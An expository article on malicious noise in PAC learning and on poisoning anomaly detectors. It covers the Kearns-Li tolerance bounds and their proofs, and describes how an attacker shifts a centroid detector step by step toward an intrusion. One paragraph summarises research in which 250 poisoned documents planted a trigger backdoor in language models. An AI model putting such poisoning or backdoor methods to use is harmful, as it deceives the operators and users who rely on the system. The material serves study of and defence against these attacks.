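# Malicious noise in learning theory and the limits of poisoning tolerance in anomaly detectors

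## Learning from data that an adversary can corrupt

Malicious noise is a model of corrupted training data from computational learning theory, which studies what programs can learn from examples and how many examples they need. In this model, each training example independently has a fixed probability of falling under the control of an adversary, who may replace it with anything. Security researchers call this kind of interference poisoning. They encountered it in practice because an intrusion detector that learns what ordinary network traffic looks like also learns from any traffic an attacker sends. Both groups have proved limits on how much corruption a learner can tolerate. Theorists state those limits as a share of the data, while early researchers on detectors stated them as a number of corrupted points, and the choice of unit matters a good deal.

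### Probably approximately correct learning

Any such limit depends on a definition of successful learning. The usual one is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. For example, a plant might survive only in soil whose acidity lies between two values that the learner doesn't know. The learner receives soil acidity readings, each labeled "survived" or "died", and must produce a rule that predicts the label of the next reading. A simple learner outputs the smallest interval that contains every "survived" reading.

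With honest labels, that interval always lies inside the true one, so the learner's only mistakes are on readings that fall in the gap at either end. Call the error we are willing to accept ε. Mark off a strip at each end of the true interval, just wide enough that a new reading lands in it with probability ε/2. (If the true interval is too improbable to hold two such strips, any guess inside it already has error below ε.) Once at least one training reading has fallen in each strip, the learner's interval reaches into both, and the two gaps together have probability at most ε. A single reading misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/2, so m independent readings all miss it with probability (1 − ε/2)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/2). The chance of missing one strip or the other is at most twice that. It drops to a chosen level δ or below once

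m ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 74 readings. Halving ε doubles this to 148, but dividing δ by ten only raises it from 74 to 120. Schapire and Palocz (2019) prove the result this way for half-lines in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, and sketch how the argument extends to intervals and to rectangles in the plane.

The ε and δ in the formula are the parameters of PAC learning in general. The accuracy ε is the largest error allowed in the learned rule, and the confidence δ is the allowed probability of exceeding that error. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition needs both. Some error has to be acceptable because finding a perfect rule could require the learner to see every rare case. Success can only be probable because an unlucky sample can mislead any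 learner. The learner must meet the standard for every distribution of examples, without knowing which one it faces, but its error is measured on the same distribution that supplied the training examples.

The learner in the soil example knows beforehand that the right rule is some interval. The set of possible target rules is the concept class, and a richer class takes more examples to learn. For a finite class of |H| rules, Servedio gives a bound of (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples, which is enough for any learner that outputs a rule from the class consistent with its whole sample. Conjunctions are rules such as "red and not metal" that require some yes-or-no attributes to hold and others to fail. With 30 attributes there are 3^30 conjunctions, since each attribute can appear plainly, appear negated or be left out. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 360 examples, although more than a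 billion different inputs are possible.

There are infinitely many intervals, so the finite bound gives no sample size for them, even though 74 readings were enough. For infinite classes, the logarithm is replaced by the VC dimension d (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Simovici's *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* shows that intervals have d = 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but with three points, no interval can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one. Linear boundaries in n dimensions have d = n + 1.

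All of this assumes correct examples, and the simplest learners depend on that assumption completely. Suppose the plant survives between pH 5 and pH 7, but the learner receives one false reading that it survived at pH 12. The smallest interval containing every "survived" reading now extends to 12, no matter how many correct readings the learner has. The standard learner for conjunctions has the same weakness. It starts with every possible condition in its rule and removes each one that a positive example violates, so a single false positive can make it remove conditions that belong there, and it never restores them. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that failure and notes another for rectangles, where the rectangle the learner is looking for may not exist once some labels are wrong.

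The chapter itself is about random classification noise, a mild kind of error in which chance sometimes flips a label but leaves the example unchanged. Many classes remain learnable at flip rates approaching one half if the learner builds its rule from frequencies over a large sample and never from a single example. Malicious errors are much harder to average out. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li let the adversary choose the whole example, knowing the target rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, which reduces the tolerable noise rate to slightly less than ε.

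### A detector that learns what is normal

The problem arises in network intrusion detection. Detection systems traditionally relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, and these rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes machine learning as a response to this weakness, because a system that has learned what normal traffic looks like can flag anything unusual, including new kinds of intrusion. Such a system often trains on normal traffic alone, which is called one-class learning.

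The centroid detector, or hypersphere detector, is about the simplest system of this kind. It represents each event as a point, a list of numbers such as the counts of certain byte sequences in a web request. Training consists of computing the mean of the n training points,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n,

and the detector then accepts a new point x if its distance from c is at most a fixed radius r. With training points (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4) the mean is (3, 2). At r = 2.5 the detector accepts (4, 3), which lies about 1.4 away, and rejects (7, 5), which lies 5 away. The rule looks crude, but Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that a kernel, a function that implicitly maps the points into a richer space, lets the same rule trace normal regions of complicated shape. They list uses in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and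 the monitoring of jet engine vibration.

A detector trained only once would soon be out of date, because network traffic changes with the time of day and system calls depend on which applications are running. So the detector keeps retraining, in the extreme case after every point. Each update takes only a little arithmetic because the detector just moves a mean. Some versions keep every point they have accepted, so each new point moves the mean less and the detector adapts ever more slowly to legitimate change. Others hold a fixed number of points and discard an old one whenever a new one arrives.

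Nobody has time to check the incoming points by hand, and an attacker can send some of them. As a precaution, the model of Barreno and colleagues retrains the detector only on points it has just accepted as normal. This keeps points far outside the sphere out of the training set, but it does little against a patient attacker. The attacker can place a point just inside the boundary, on the side facing the intrusion they want to get through. The detector accepts the point, which pulls the mean, the sphere's centre, towards it by about r/n, or a thousandth of the radius for a detector holding 1,000 points. The sphere moves with its centre, so the next point can sit slightly further out, and the attacker can repeat the step until the intrusion itself falls inside. How many points this takes depends heavily on whether the detector ever discards old ones.

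Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker's access in terms of file permissions, with the attacker able to append to the training data but not rewrite what is already there. They also assume that the attacker knows the detector exactly at every moment. This follows the usual security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They argue that the assumption is also fairly realistic here, because someone who can listen to traffic on its way to the protected application sees roughly the data on which the detector trains.

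### Poisoning, evasion and false alarms

Barreno and colleagues use "intrusion" for an attempt to compromise a computer system and "attack" for an attempt to compromise the learner that protects it. They sort attacks by how the attacker influences the learner. Causative attacks, commonly called poisoning, alter what the learner learns by influencing its training data. Exploratory attacks leave training alone and look for weaknesses in the finished rule. Evasion, which security researchers also call mimicry, is an exploratory attack in which the attacker disguises an intrusion so that the trained detector takes it for normal traffic. Evasion needs no access to the training data, so a guarantee against poisoning does not protect against it.

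The harm can also take two forms. An integrity attack gets an intrusion accepted as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless and its operator may switch it off. Either can happen with or without poisoning. For example, an attacker might corrupt training until the detector rejects legitimate web connections, or might flood an uncorrupted detector with junk that sets off alarms, which Kloft and Laskov call a "red herring" attack. An attacker who drags the centre of a detector towards an intrusion also drags it away from some of the honest traffic, and the resulting false alarms may reveal the attack.

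Barreno and colleagues add a third distinction, between a targeted attacker, who wants one particular intrusion let through, and an indiscriminate one, who will accept any. Their analysis of the centroid detector considers a targeted integrity attack carried out by poisoning the training data. The PAC adversary is closer to the indiscriminate attacker, since it succeeds whenever the learned rule's total error exceeds ε, wherever the errors fall.

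### A fraction of the data or a number of points

Suppose an attacker has corrupted 250 training points. That is 25% of a training set of 1,000 but only 0.025% of a set of a million, so a guarantee that holds up to 5% corruption applies to the larger set and not the smaller one. But if the damage depends only on the number of corrupted points, the larger set is no safer, and collecting more data makes the attack easier because the attacker has more places to insert the 250 points.

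The PAC model measures corruption as a rate because the learner can ask for as many examples as it wants, and the adversary corrupts each with the same probability η. A bigger sample brings proportionally more corruption, so a count of corrupted examples would mean little. The attacker of a detector has to craft and send every point, so the natural measure is effort, which Barreno and colleagues define as the total number of attack points.

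Whether the number or the fraction of false readings determines the damage depends on the learner. One false reading is enough to ruin the smallest-interval learner, however large the sample, so only the number matters. If the learner first discards the highest 1% and the lowest 1% of the "survived" readings, the fraction matters instead, because an attacker must corrupt more than 1% of those readings to stretch the interval past the honest ones.

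Recent experiments on language models suggest that the success of poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, for instance 0.1%, which for the largest model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The poisoned models behaved normally until the trigger appeared, and a limit on average error does not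 rule out such narrow damage.

The earliest work limited the fraction of the data that an adversary could corrupt. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, added malicious errors to the PAC model a year after proposing it, and Kearns and Li worked out the general limits of learning with such errors in a 1988 conference paper and a 1993 journal version. In 1999 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz strengthened the adversary in their "nasty noise" model, letting it see the whole sample before choosing what to corrupt. Blaine Nelson's 2005 master's thesis at Berkeley and a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues limited the number of points instead of the fraction. Kloft and Laskov, in work published between 2010 and 2012, returned to the fraction by limiting the attacker to a share of a detector's incoming traffic. They took little else from the older theory, complaining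 that its results had no connection to the learning algorithms then in use.

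## The highest rate of malicious error any learner can tolerate

The main result of Kearns and Li applies to every learning algorithm. A learner that must reach an error below ε on every distribution of examples cannot tolerate malicious noise at or above a rate of ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. The proof uses only two candidate rules and four points. A second theorem sets a much lower limit for learners that train on positive examples alone.

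### Two sources of examples

Kearns and Li give the learner two sources of examples. One returns positive examples of the target rule from a distribution D⁺, and the other returns negative examples from D⁻. In the soil example, the first source would supply acidity readings from places where the plant survived, and the second, readings from places where it died. The learner chooses which source to draw from, and the readings need no labels because the source implies the label.

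With two distributions, a rule has two error rates: the probability that it rejects a draw from D⁺ and the probability that it accepts a draw from D⁻. The learner must keep both below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Many later authors use a single source of labeled examples instead. The two versions are equivalent for most purposes, but separate sources make it easy to study learners that use only one.

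Under malicious noise, each draw independently has probability η of returning a point chosen by the adversary instead of an honest example. The positive source may therefore return a negative example, or a point that honest data would never contain. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, both distributions, the noise rate and the learner's current internal state. It does not know the learner's future coin tosses or the honest points still to come. It also cannot choose which draws it controls, though the adversary in the later nasty noise model can.

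The noise affects only training. Both error rates are measured on honest draws from D⁺ and D⁻, so the learner doesn't have to predict what the adversary would do next.

Kearns and Li meant their malicious error model to cover accidents as much as deliberate attacks. Their examples are an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable transmission equipment. They argued that failing hardware can corrupt data in ways that no simple probability model describes, and that a theory that assumes nothing about the distribution of examples should not assume well-behaved errors either.

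For a given ε and δ, the tolerable noise rate of a concept class is the largest η at which some learner succeeds for every target rule in the class and every choice of D⁺ and D⁻. The definition does not limit the learner's running time or the number of examples it draws, so an upper bound on the tolerable rate applies to every algorithm.

### Random label noise costs data

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the random label noise model in 1988. It flips each label with probability η and, unlike malicious noise, places no ceiling below one half on the noise rate a learner can tolerate.

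Suppose a rule has true error R. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is honest, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the rule is right and the label is flipped, which has probability η(1 − R). Added together, these give a disagreement rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R.

For any η below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with a larger true error also disagrees with more of the noisy labels. The noise moves every rule's disagreement rate towards one half, which shrinks the differences between the rates, but a learner with enough data to measure those differences can still pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. At η = 0.4, for example, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule with true error 0.1 disagrees with 42%.

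Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, works out how much data is enough. For a finite class of |H| rules and a known upper bound η on the noise rate,

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples suffice. For conjunctions over 30 attributes at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, honest data required 360 examples. With random label noise the formula gives about 11,500 at η = 0.1, about 183,000 at η = 0.4 and about 18 million at η = 0.49. The cost grows without limit as η approaches 1/2, but it is finite at every rate below that. Computation need not be an obstacle either, at least for conjunctions. Servedio notes that Angluin and Laird found an efficient algorithm for them that works at any rate below 1/2.

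### Two rules that produce the same data

Against malicious noise, extra data stops helping at a much lower error rate. Kearns and Li prove this with a technique they call the method of induced distributions. The induced distribution is the distribution of all examples the learner receives, both honest and false. They look for two different rules, and an adversary for each, such that the induced distribution is the same whichever rule is true.

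The concept class has to be what Kearns and Li call "distinct", as almost any class of interest is. A distinct class contains two rules, c₁ and c₂, for which there is a point u that only c₁ accepts, a point w that only c₂ accepts, a point v that both accept and a point x that both reject. In the soil example, let c₁ be the rule that the plant survives between pH 5 and pH 7, and c₂ the rule that it survives between pH 6 and pH 8. Then u can be pH 5.5, v 6.5, w 7.5 and x 9.

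Next, choose honest distributions that make u and w rare.

- If c₁ is true, the positive source returns u with probability ε and v with probability 1 − ε. The negative source returns w with probability ε and x with probability 1 − ε.
- If c₂ is true, u and w change places. The positive source returns w with probability ε and v otherwise, and the negative source returns u with probability ε and x otherwise.

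If ε is at most 1/2, a learned rule that misclassifies any of the four points has an error of at least ε on one of the two sources. Success requires both errors to be strictly below ε, so the learner has to classify all four points correctly.

The adversary returns the rare point that belongs to the other source. If c₁ is true, it inserts w into the positive source and u into the negative source. If c₂ is true, it swaps the two points. The learner then receives each point with the following probabilities.

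| Source | Point | If c₁ is true | If c₂ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | u | (1 − η)ε | η |
| Positive | v | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| Positive | w | η | (1 − η)ε |
| Negative | u | η | (1 − η)ε |
| Negative | w | (1 − η)ε | η |
| Negative | x | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |

The last two columns are identical exactly when (1 − η)ε = η. Moving the η terms to one side gives ε = η(1 + ε), and so

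η = ε/(1 + ε).

At that noise rate the data have the same distribution whichever rule is true, so the learner outputs any given rule with the same probability in both cases. No output is right in both, because the learner must accept u and reject w if c₁ is true, and do the reverse if c₂ is true. The learner's probabilities of success under c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2. For any δ below 1/2, this contradicts the requirement that the learner succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

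A higher noise rate can't help the learner, since the adversary doesn't have to corrupt every draw it controls. If η is 0.2 and the critical rate is 0.0909, the adversary inserts a false point on about 45% of the draws it controls and returns an honest draw on the rest. The induced distributions then coincide as before, so the tolerable rate must be strictly below ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1 the ceiling is 1/11, or about 0.0909. At that rate, 1,100 draws from the positive source contain on average 900 readings at pH 6.5, 100 at pH 5.5 and 100 at pH 7.5. One of the two groups of 100 is false, but the data don't show which. The negative source doesn't help, because it also returns about 100 readings at each of those two values, along with 900 at pH 9. For ε = 0.01 the ceiling is 1/101, or about 0.0099. As a rule of thumb, Kearns and Li write that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error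 in the data.

More draws would only measure the same frequencies more precisely. Unlimited computing power is no use either, because there is nothing in the data for it to find. Below the ceiling, data become useful again. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the learner knows that it faces this particular adversary, so that it can simply check which of 5.5 and 7.5 turns up more often in the positive source. At η = 0.05 the honest value has probability 0.095 and the false one has probability 0.05, and about 190 draws are enough to pick correctly 95% of the time. At η = 0.09 the two probabilities are 0.091 and 0.09, and the same confidence takes about 490,000 draws. At 1/11 no number is enough. (Algorithms that approach the ceiling against every adversary do exist.)

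### Why the adversary needs so little

The ceiling is close to ε because the learner can fail by misclassifying a small region, about which it gets little honest evidence. When c₁ is true, honest readings at pH 5.5 make up a fraction (1 − η)ε of the positive draws. The adversary only has to supply an equal amount of false evidence to the contrary, and the abundant honest data at 6.5 and 9 don't help the learner classify the disputed points.

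This strategy depends on choosing which points to insert. If the adversary still controls each example with probability η but can change only the label, then on average at least 1 − η of the labels at any given point are correct. For η below 1/2, correct labels are therefore in the majority even where examples are rare. Diochnos shows that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements needs no more data against this adversary than against random label flips. So a hostile choice of labels does little harm in itself, and the tolerable error rate drops from 1/2 to about ε because the adversary can concentrate its errors on one rare point.

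Diochnos also gives a two-point version of the proof for a single source of labeled examples. Take two conjunctions, "red and metal" and "red, metal and round". Both accept a round red metal object, but only the first accepts a red metal object that isn't round. Suppose an honest example is the round object with probability 1 − ε and the non-round object with probability ε. Whenever the adversary gets to choose an example, it shows the non-round object with the wrong label. At η = ε/(1 + ε), the learner is equally likely to see that object labeled "yes" or "no", whichever conjunction is true.

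Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives ε = η/(1 − η), the lowest error that a learner can guarantee at noise rate η if its rule gives a fixed answer at each point. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the result in this form. The lowest guaranteed error is about 5.3% at 5% malicious noise, about 11% at 10%, and about 33% at 25%. At a noise rate of one third it reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

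### Rules that toss coins

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the learned rule always giving the same answer at the same point. If the learner tosses one coin during training to choose between c₁ and c₂, it will choose the wrong rule half the time, and the theorem still holds. But the learner could also output a rule that classifies each reading at 5.5 or 7.5 by a fresh coin toss. Such a rule rejects half of the honest positive examples at the disputed point and accepts half of the honest negative ones. Its error on each source is ε/2, whichever of c₁ and c₂ is true, so it meets the standard.

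In a remark on their definitions, Kearns and Li write that all their results also hold for rules that toss coins. The example above shows that this is not true of the exact ceiling in Theorem 1. The argument can be repaired by giving the rare points probability 2ε instead of ε. A fair coin then has an error of exactly ε on each source, which is too much, and a biased coin that does better when c₁ is true does worse when c₂ is true. The adversary now has to match twice as much honest evidence, so the condition becomes (1 − η)2ε = η, and the ceiling rises to

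η = 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

That is about 0.167 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.0196 for ε = 0.01, nearly double the earlier figures. It also explains why Servedio gives the Kearns-Li threshold as 2ε/(1 + 2ε) while most other authors give ε/(1 + ε).

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner using randomized prediction rules can get its error below half of η/(1 − η), and asked whether a learner could reach this bound with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that one can, to within any chosen margin, for every class of finite VC dimension.

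Blanc also found that the advantage of coin tossing comes from "heavy" points, which are single points that appear repeatedly in the data. Suppose the disputed readings were instead spread over thousands of slightly different acidity values near 5.5 and 7.5. The learner could then toss a coin for each value in advance and record the results in a fixed rule. That rule would be wrong on about half of the values, much as if it tossed a coin for each prediction. It would not be an interval, but PAC learning does not generally require the learned rule to belong to the concept class. The stricter ceiling ε/(1 + ε) therefore applies to fixed rules when honest data can repeat a rare point many times, and a guarantee covering every distribution has to allow for that case.

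### Learning from positive examples alone

Some learners, such as the standard one for conjunctions, use only positive examples, and a detector trained only on normal traffic is in a similar position. Such a learner must still produce a rule with small error on both D⁺ and D⁻. Theorem 2 of Kearns and Li shows that never drawing from D⁻ makes it far more vulnerable to malicious error.

The theorem applies to classes that are "positive t-splittable". Such a class contains t rules c₁, …, c_t, and there are t points u₁, …, u_t for which each rule c_j rejects its own point u_j and accepts all the others. There must also be one more point v that all t rules accept. For such a class, and for small enough δ, a learner that uses only positive examples tolerates malicious noise only at rates below

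ε/(t − 1).

Conjunctions over n attributes are n-splittable. For example, suppose a factory runs 101 checks on each item, and customers reject an item only if it fails one particular check. The learner has to work out which check matters. Rule c_j accepts an item if it passes check j, regardless of the other checks. The point u_j is an item that fails check j and passes the rest, and v is an item that passes every check.

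Suppose check j is the one that matters. Let honest positive examples be v with probability 1 − ε, and let them be each of the other 100 single-failure items with probability ε/100. Let every negative example be u_j. Whenever the adversary controls a draw, it returns u_j, an item that fails the one check that matters, as though customers had accepted it. In general, the positive source then returns

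- v with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε),
- each u_i other than u_j with probability (1 − η)ε/(t − 1),
- u_j with probability η.

If the second and third probabilities are equal, all the single-failure items are equally common, and the data look the same whichever check matters. This happens at η = s/(1 + s), which is slightly below s, where s = ε/(t − 1).

For ε = 0.1 and t = 101, the critical rate is just under 0.001. In 100,100 positive examples, the learner would see about 90,000 items that pass every check and, for each of the 101 checks, about 100 items that fail only that check. Only the 100 false examples fail check j, the one that matters. A learner with negative examples would identify check j at once, since every honest negative example fails it.

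It remains to show that the learner can't get round this confusion. Rejecting all the single-failure items would be a mistake, because the 100 harmless ones make up a fraction ε of the positive distribution, and an error of ε is too large. So the learned rule has to accept at least one harmless u_i, and it must do so with probability at least 1 − δ. There are t − 1 harmless points, so at least one of them, say u_k, is accepted with probability at least (1 − δ)/(t − 1). Now suppose that check k had been the one that mattered. The data would have looked the same, and the learner would have accepted u_k just as often. But every negative example would then be u_k, so accepting it would mean an error of 100% on the negative distribution. The learner would fail with probability at least (1 − δ)/(t − 1), which is more than δ whenever

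δ < 1/t.

The proof needs this condition. Kearns and Li point out that a learner facing this adversary could pick one u_i at random, accept it along with v, and reject the rest. Its error on positive examples would be just below ε, and it would fail only if it picked the harmful item, which has probability 1/t. They leave open whether a different proof could remove the condition.

With 101 checks, the bound of 0.001 applies only if δ is below about 0.0099. At the more usual δ = 0.05, it doesn't apply, because a random pick among 101 items fails rarely enough to meet the standard. The argument still works with a smaller group of rules from the same class. The largest t for which 1/t exceeds 0.05 is 19, which gives a limit of 0.1/18, or about 0.0056. At a fixed δ, the theorem therefore never lowers the limit below roughly ε times δ, however rich the class. The limit keeps shrinking as t grows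 only if δ shrinks too, which requires a more reliable learner.

The number t grows with the VC dimension d. If the class can label d points in every possible way, one of them can serve as v and the others as the u points, so t is at least d − 1. (Kearns and Li put it at d.) For high-dimensional classes and small δ, the limit falls roughly as ε/d. The ceiling in Theorem 1 is the same for every distinct class, whatever its VC dimension.

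Theorem 2 also holds for random label noise, so even accidental errors do this much damage to a learner that uses only positive examples. In the factory example every negative item is u_j, so negative items that occasionally entered the positive source by chance would corrupt the data exactly as the adversary does. A learner of conjunctions over 101 attributes can tolerate random label noise at any rate below 1/2 if it uses both kinds of example, but with ε = 0.1 and a small enough δ it can tolerate less than 0.001 if it uses only positive ones. Kearns and Li also prove the weaker but more general result that, for almost any class, a learner restricted to positive examples tolerates random label noise only below ε/(1 + ε).

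### Valiant's guess

When Valiant introduced malicious errors in 1985, he gave an algorithm that learns conjunctions from positive examples and calculated how much noise it could tolerate. The result led him to suggest that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li describe some of their results as a formal verification of this intuition, at least for malicious errors and learners that must handle every distribution. Servedio also writes that their work corroborated it.

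Valiant's guess has the strongest support for the kind of learner he analysed. Even when that learner is allowed to be wrong one time in ten, its limit is below one in a thousand, which is very low. Theorem 1 gives the guess more qualified support. It shows that the noise rate must be low compared with the accuracy the learner needs, but a learner that can accept 10% error may still cope with nearly 9% malicious noise. Kearns and Li found this somewhat encouraging, and wrote that a learner can compensate for errors of any kind if the rate of error can be kept small.

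Both theorems also depend on requiring the learner to succeed on every distribution, because each proof uses a distribution chosen to put a small amount of probability exactly where the candidate rules disagree. Assumptions about the data can exclude such distributions. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning linear boundaries that depend on only s of d attributes. It assumes that the examples are concentrated, so that extreme values are rare, and that they keep a margin from the boundary. Under those assumptions, the algorithm tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise, which does not have to shrink as ε does, and needs a number of examples proportional to s² and the fifth power of log d.

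## Algorithms that approach the limit, and what they cost

With enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner can tolerate malicious noise at any rate below the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) by finding the rule in the concept class that disagrees with the fewest examples. But the amount of data it needs grows without limit as the noise approaches the ceiling, and for many classes nobody knows a fast way to find the best-fitting rule. The known fast algorithms tolerate much less noise, unless the honest data follow a convenient distribution.

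### Any rule that fits most of the sample

Suppose a learner draws m examples from each of its two sources and finds a rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of each batch. By Theorem 7 of Kearns and Li, this rule very probably has error below ε on both sources if η is below ε/4 and m is large enough.

To see why, take a bad rule, one with an error of at least ε on the positive source. Each draw is honest with probability 1 − η, and the rule gets an honest draw wrong with probability at least ε. So whatever the adversary does, the rule disagrees with each draw with probability at least (1 − η)ε, which is more than 3ε/4. To slip through, it must disagree with no more than εm/2 of the draws, a third fewer than expected. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of chance events strays from its average, puts the probability of that at e^(−εm/24) or less. If the class contains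 |H| rules, the probability that any bad one slips through is at most |H| times as large, and it drops to δ/2 once

m ≥ (24/ε)(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)).

The learner also needs some rule to pass the test. The true rule almost certainly will, because it disagrees only with false examples, which make up less than ε/4 of the draws on average.

For conjunctions over 30 attributes at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 8,800 examples from each source, compared with 360 in total when the data is honest. With the larger sample, the learner can tolerate any malicious noise rate below 2.5%.

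The ceiling at ε = 0.1 is 9.1%, so this leaves a lot of room for improvement. The learner can tolerate more noise by picking the best-fitting rule instead of any rule that passes a fixed test. Suppose it draws labeled examples from a single source, as in most later work. On average, the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the draws, and a bad rule disagrees with at least (1 − η)ε. The true rule therefore fits better exactly when η < (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to η < ε/(1 + ε). At any noise rate below the ceiling, a large enough sample will reveal the difference.

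### The price in data near the ceiling

The required sample size depends on how far the noise rate η is below its limit, Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η. The two disagreement rates differ by (1 − η)ε − η = (1 + ε)Δ. When Δ is small, both rates are close to ε, so detecting the difference takes on the order of ε/Δ² draws.

In their 1999 paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that every learner for a class of VC dimension d needs at least on the order of

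ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The ε/Δ² is the cost of telling two rules apart, as in the earlier example with disputed readings at pH 5.5 and 7.5. The d/Δ is there because the adversary can spend all its noise on one disputed point. That alone can force an error of η/(1 − η) on a learner with a fixed rule, and leaves it an allowance of only about Δ for all its other mistakes. Learning the rest of the rule that accurately takes on the order of d/Δ examples even if they are all honest.

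With ε = 0.1, η = 0.08 and d = 10, Δ is about 0.0109, ε/Δ² is about 840 and d/Δ is about 920, for a total of roughly 1,760 draws. Without malicious noise, the comparable rough estimate is d/ε, or 100. At η = 0.09 the total rises to about 132,000. These figures leave out constants, which are not negligible. In the pH example, a learner choosing between only two rules needed about 490,000 draws at η = 0.09, four times ε/Δ².

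Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements doesn't always require the fewest examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that it can need on the order of dε/Δ² examples, or about 8,400 at η = 0.08 and 1.2 million at η = 0.09. For some classes, such as unions of at most d intervals, they found efficient algorithms whose sample sizes come close to the lower bound.

### What coin tossing gains

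Randomized rules can halve the lowest error a learner can guarantee. At η = 0.08, it falls from 8.7% for fixed rules to 4.3%. In 1999, the only known way to approach the lower figure was to memorize the data, which required a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to d, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could reach 6/7 of the fixed-rule error, about 7.5% here, but their method required a combinatorial search with no known efficient implementation.

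Blanc's algorithm comes within any chosen excess β of the lower figure using on the order of d/β² examples. For d = 10 and β = 0.01, that is about 100,000, again without constants. A learner that will settle for slightly more than half the fixed-rule error needs only on the order of d/β, about 1,000, up to logarithmic factors. (The same learner also copes with nasty noise, at a larger error.)

The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of rules from the class. For each input it computes their average vote t, which runs from −1 if all of them reject to +1 if all of them accept. A rule drawn at random by weight would accept the input with probability (1 + t)/2. Blanc's predictor favors the majority more strongly. For example, if rules with 75% of the weight accept, it accepts with probability at least 5/6. In each round the algorithm looks for a rule that, if it were the true one, would make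 the current predictor too inaccurate, and gives that rule more weight. It stops when it finds none. The predictor's error is then acceptable for every rule that could have labeled the uncorrupted part of the sample, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify that part.

The extra lean towards the majority is necessary. Blanc proved that a learner restricted to picking at random among rules of the class cannot always reach the optimal error, even with unlimited data.

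The algorithm takes on the order of 1/β rounds, and in each round it must find the rule in the class that best fits a reweighted sample. Blanc assumes a subroutine for this step, so whether the whole algorithm is fast depends on whether a fast subroutine is known for the class.

### Counting switches

The computation is easy for some classes, such as symmetric functions. The output of a symmetric function depends only on how many of its inputs are on, though the pattern may be irregular. For example, a machine with n = 100 switches might run only when 3, 40 or 41 of them are on.

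In Theorem 11, Kearns and Li give an algorithm for learning rules that depend only on how many switches are on. With 100 switches, the learner counts the positive and negative draws for each possible number of switches on, from 0 to 100. It accepts a number if it has at least as many positive draws as negative ones.

Suppose the machine doesn't run with 17 switches on, so every positive draw with 17 on is false. If the learner wrongly accepts 17, it disagrees with the negative draws there, but there are no more of these than of the positive draws. For every number of switches, the learner disagrees with the smaller tally, and at least one of the two tallies consists entirely of false examples. So it disagrees with no more examples than the adversary inserted. At noise rates up to ε/8, the number of disagreements is very probably small enough for Theorem 7 to apply. With ε = 0.1, the learner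 tolerates 1.25% noise, and at δ = 0.05 the formula in Theorem 7 gives a requirement of about 17,700 draws from each source.

With only positive examples, the learner has nothing to compare its tally with and needs a fixed threshold. Kearns and Li have it accept a number that makes up at least ε/(4n) of the draws, here 0.025%. The threshold must be this low because the learner might reject honest positive examples at many different numbers, and these must total less than ε/2 of the sample. But an adversary can put all its false examples on a single number, so the noise rate must also stay below the threshold. The proof covers noise rates up to ε/(8n), or 0.0125%, a hundredth of the rate with both sources. The learner also needs about 200,000 draws.

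A better algorithm could improve the constants but not the order of magnitude, because for small δ no learner that uses only positive examples can tolerate a malicious noise rate above ε/(n − 1).

### Rerunning a learner until its data are clean

Theorem 12 converts any efficient learner for honest data into one that tolerates some malicious noise. Suppose the original learner needs s examples to reach error ε/8 with probability one half. In one run on noisy data, all s examples are likely to be honest only if the noise rate η is around 1/s or less, which is 0.001 for s = 1,000.

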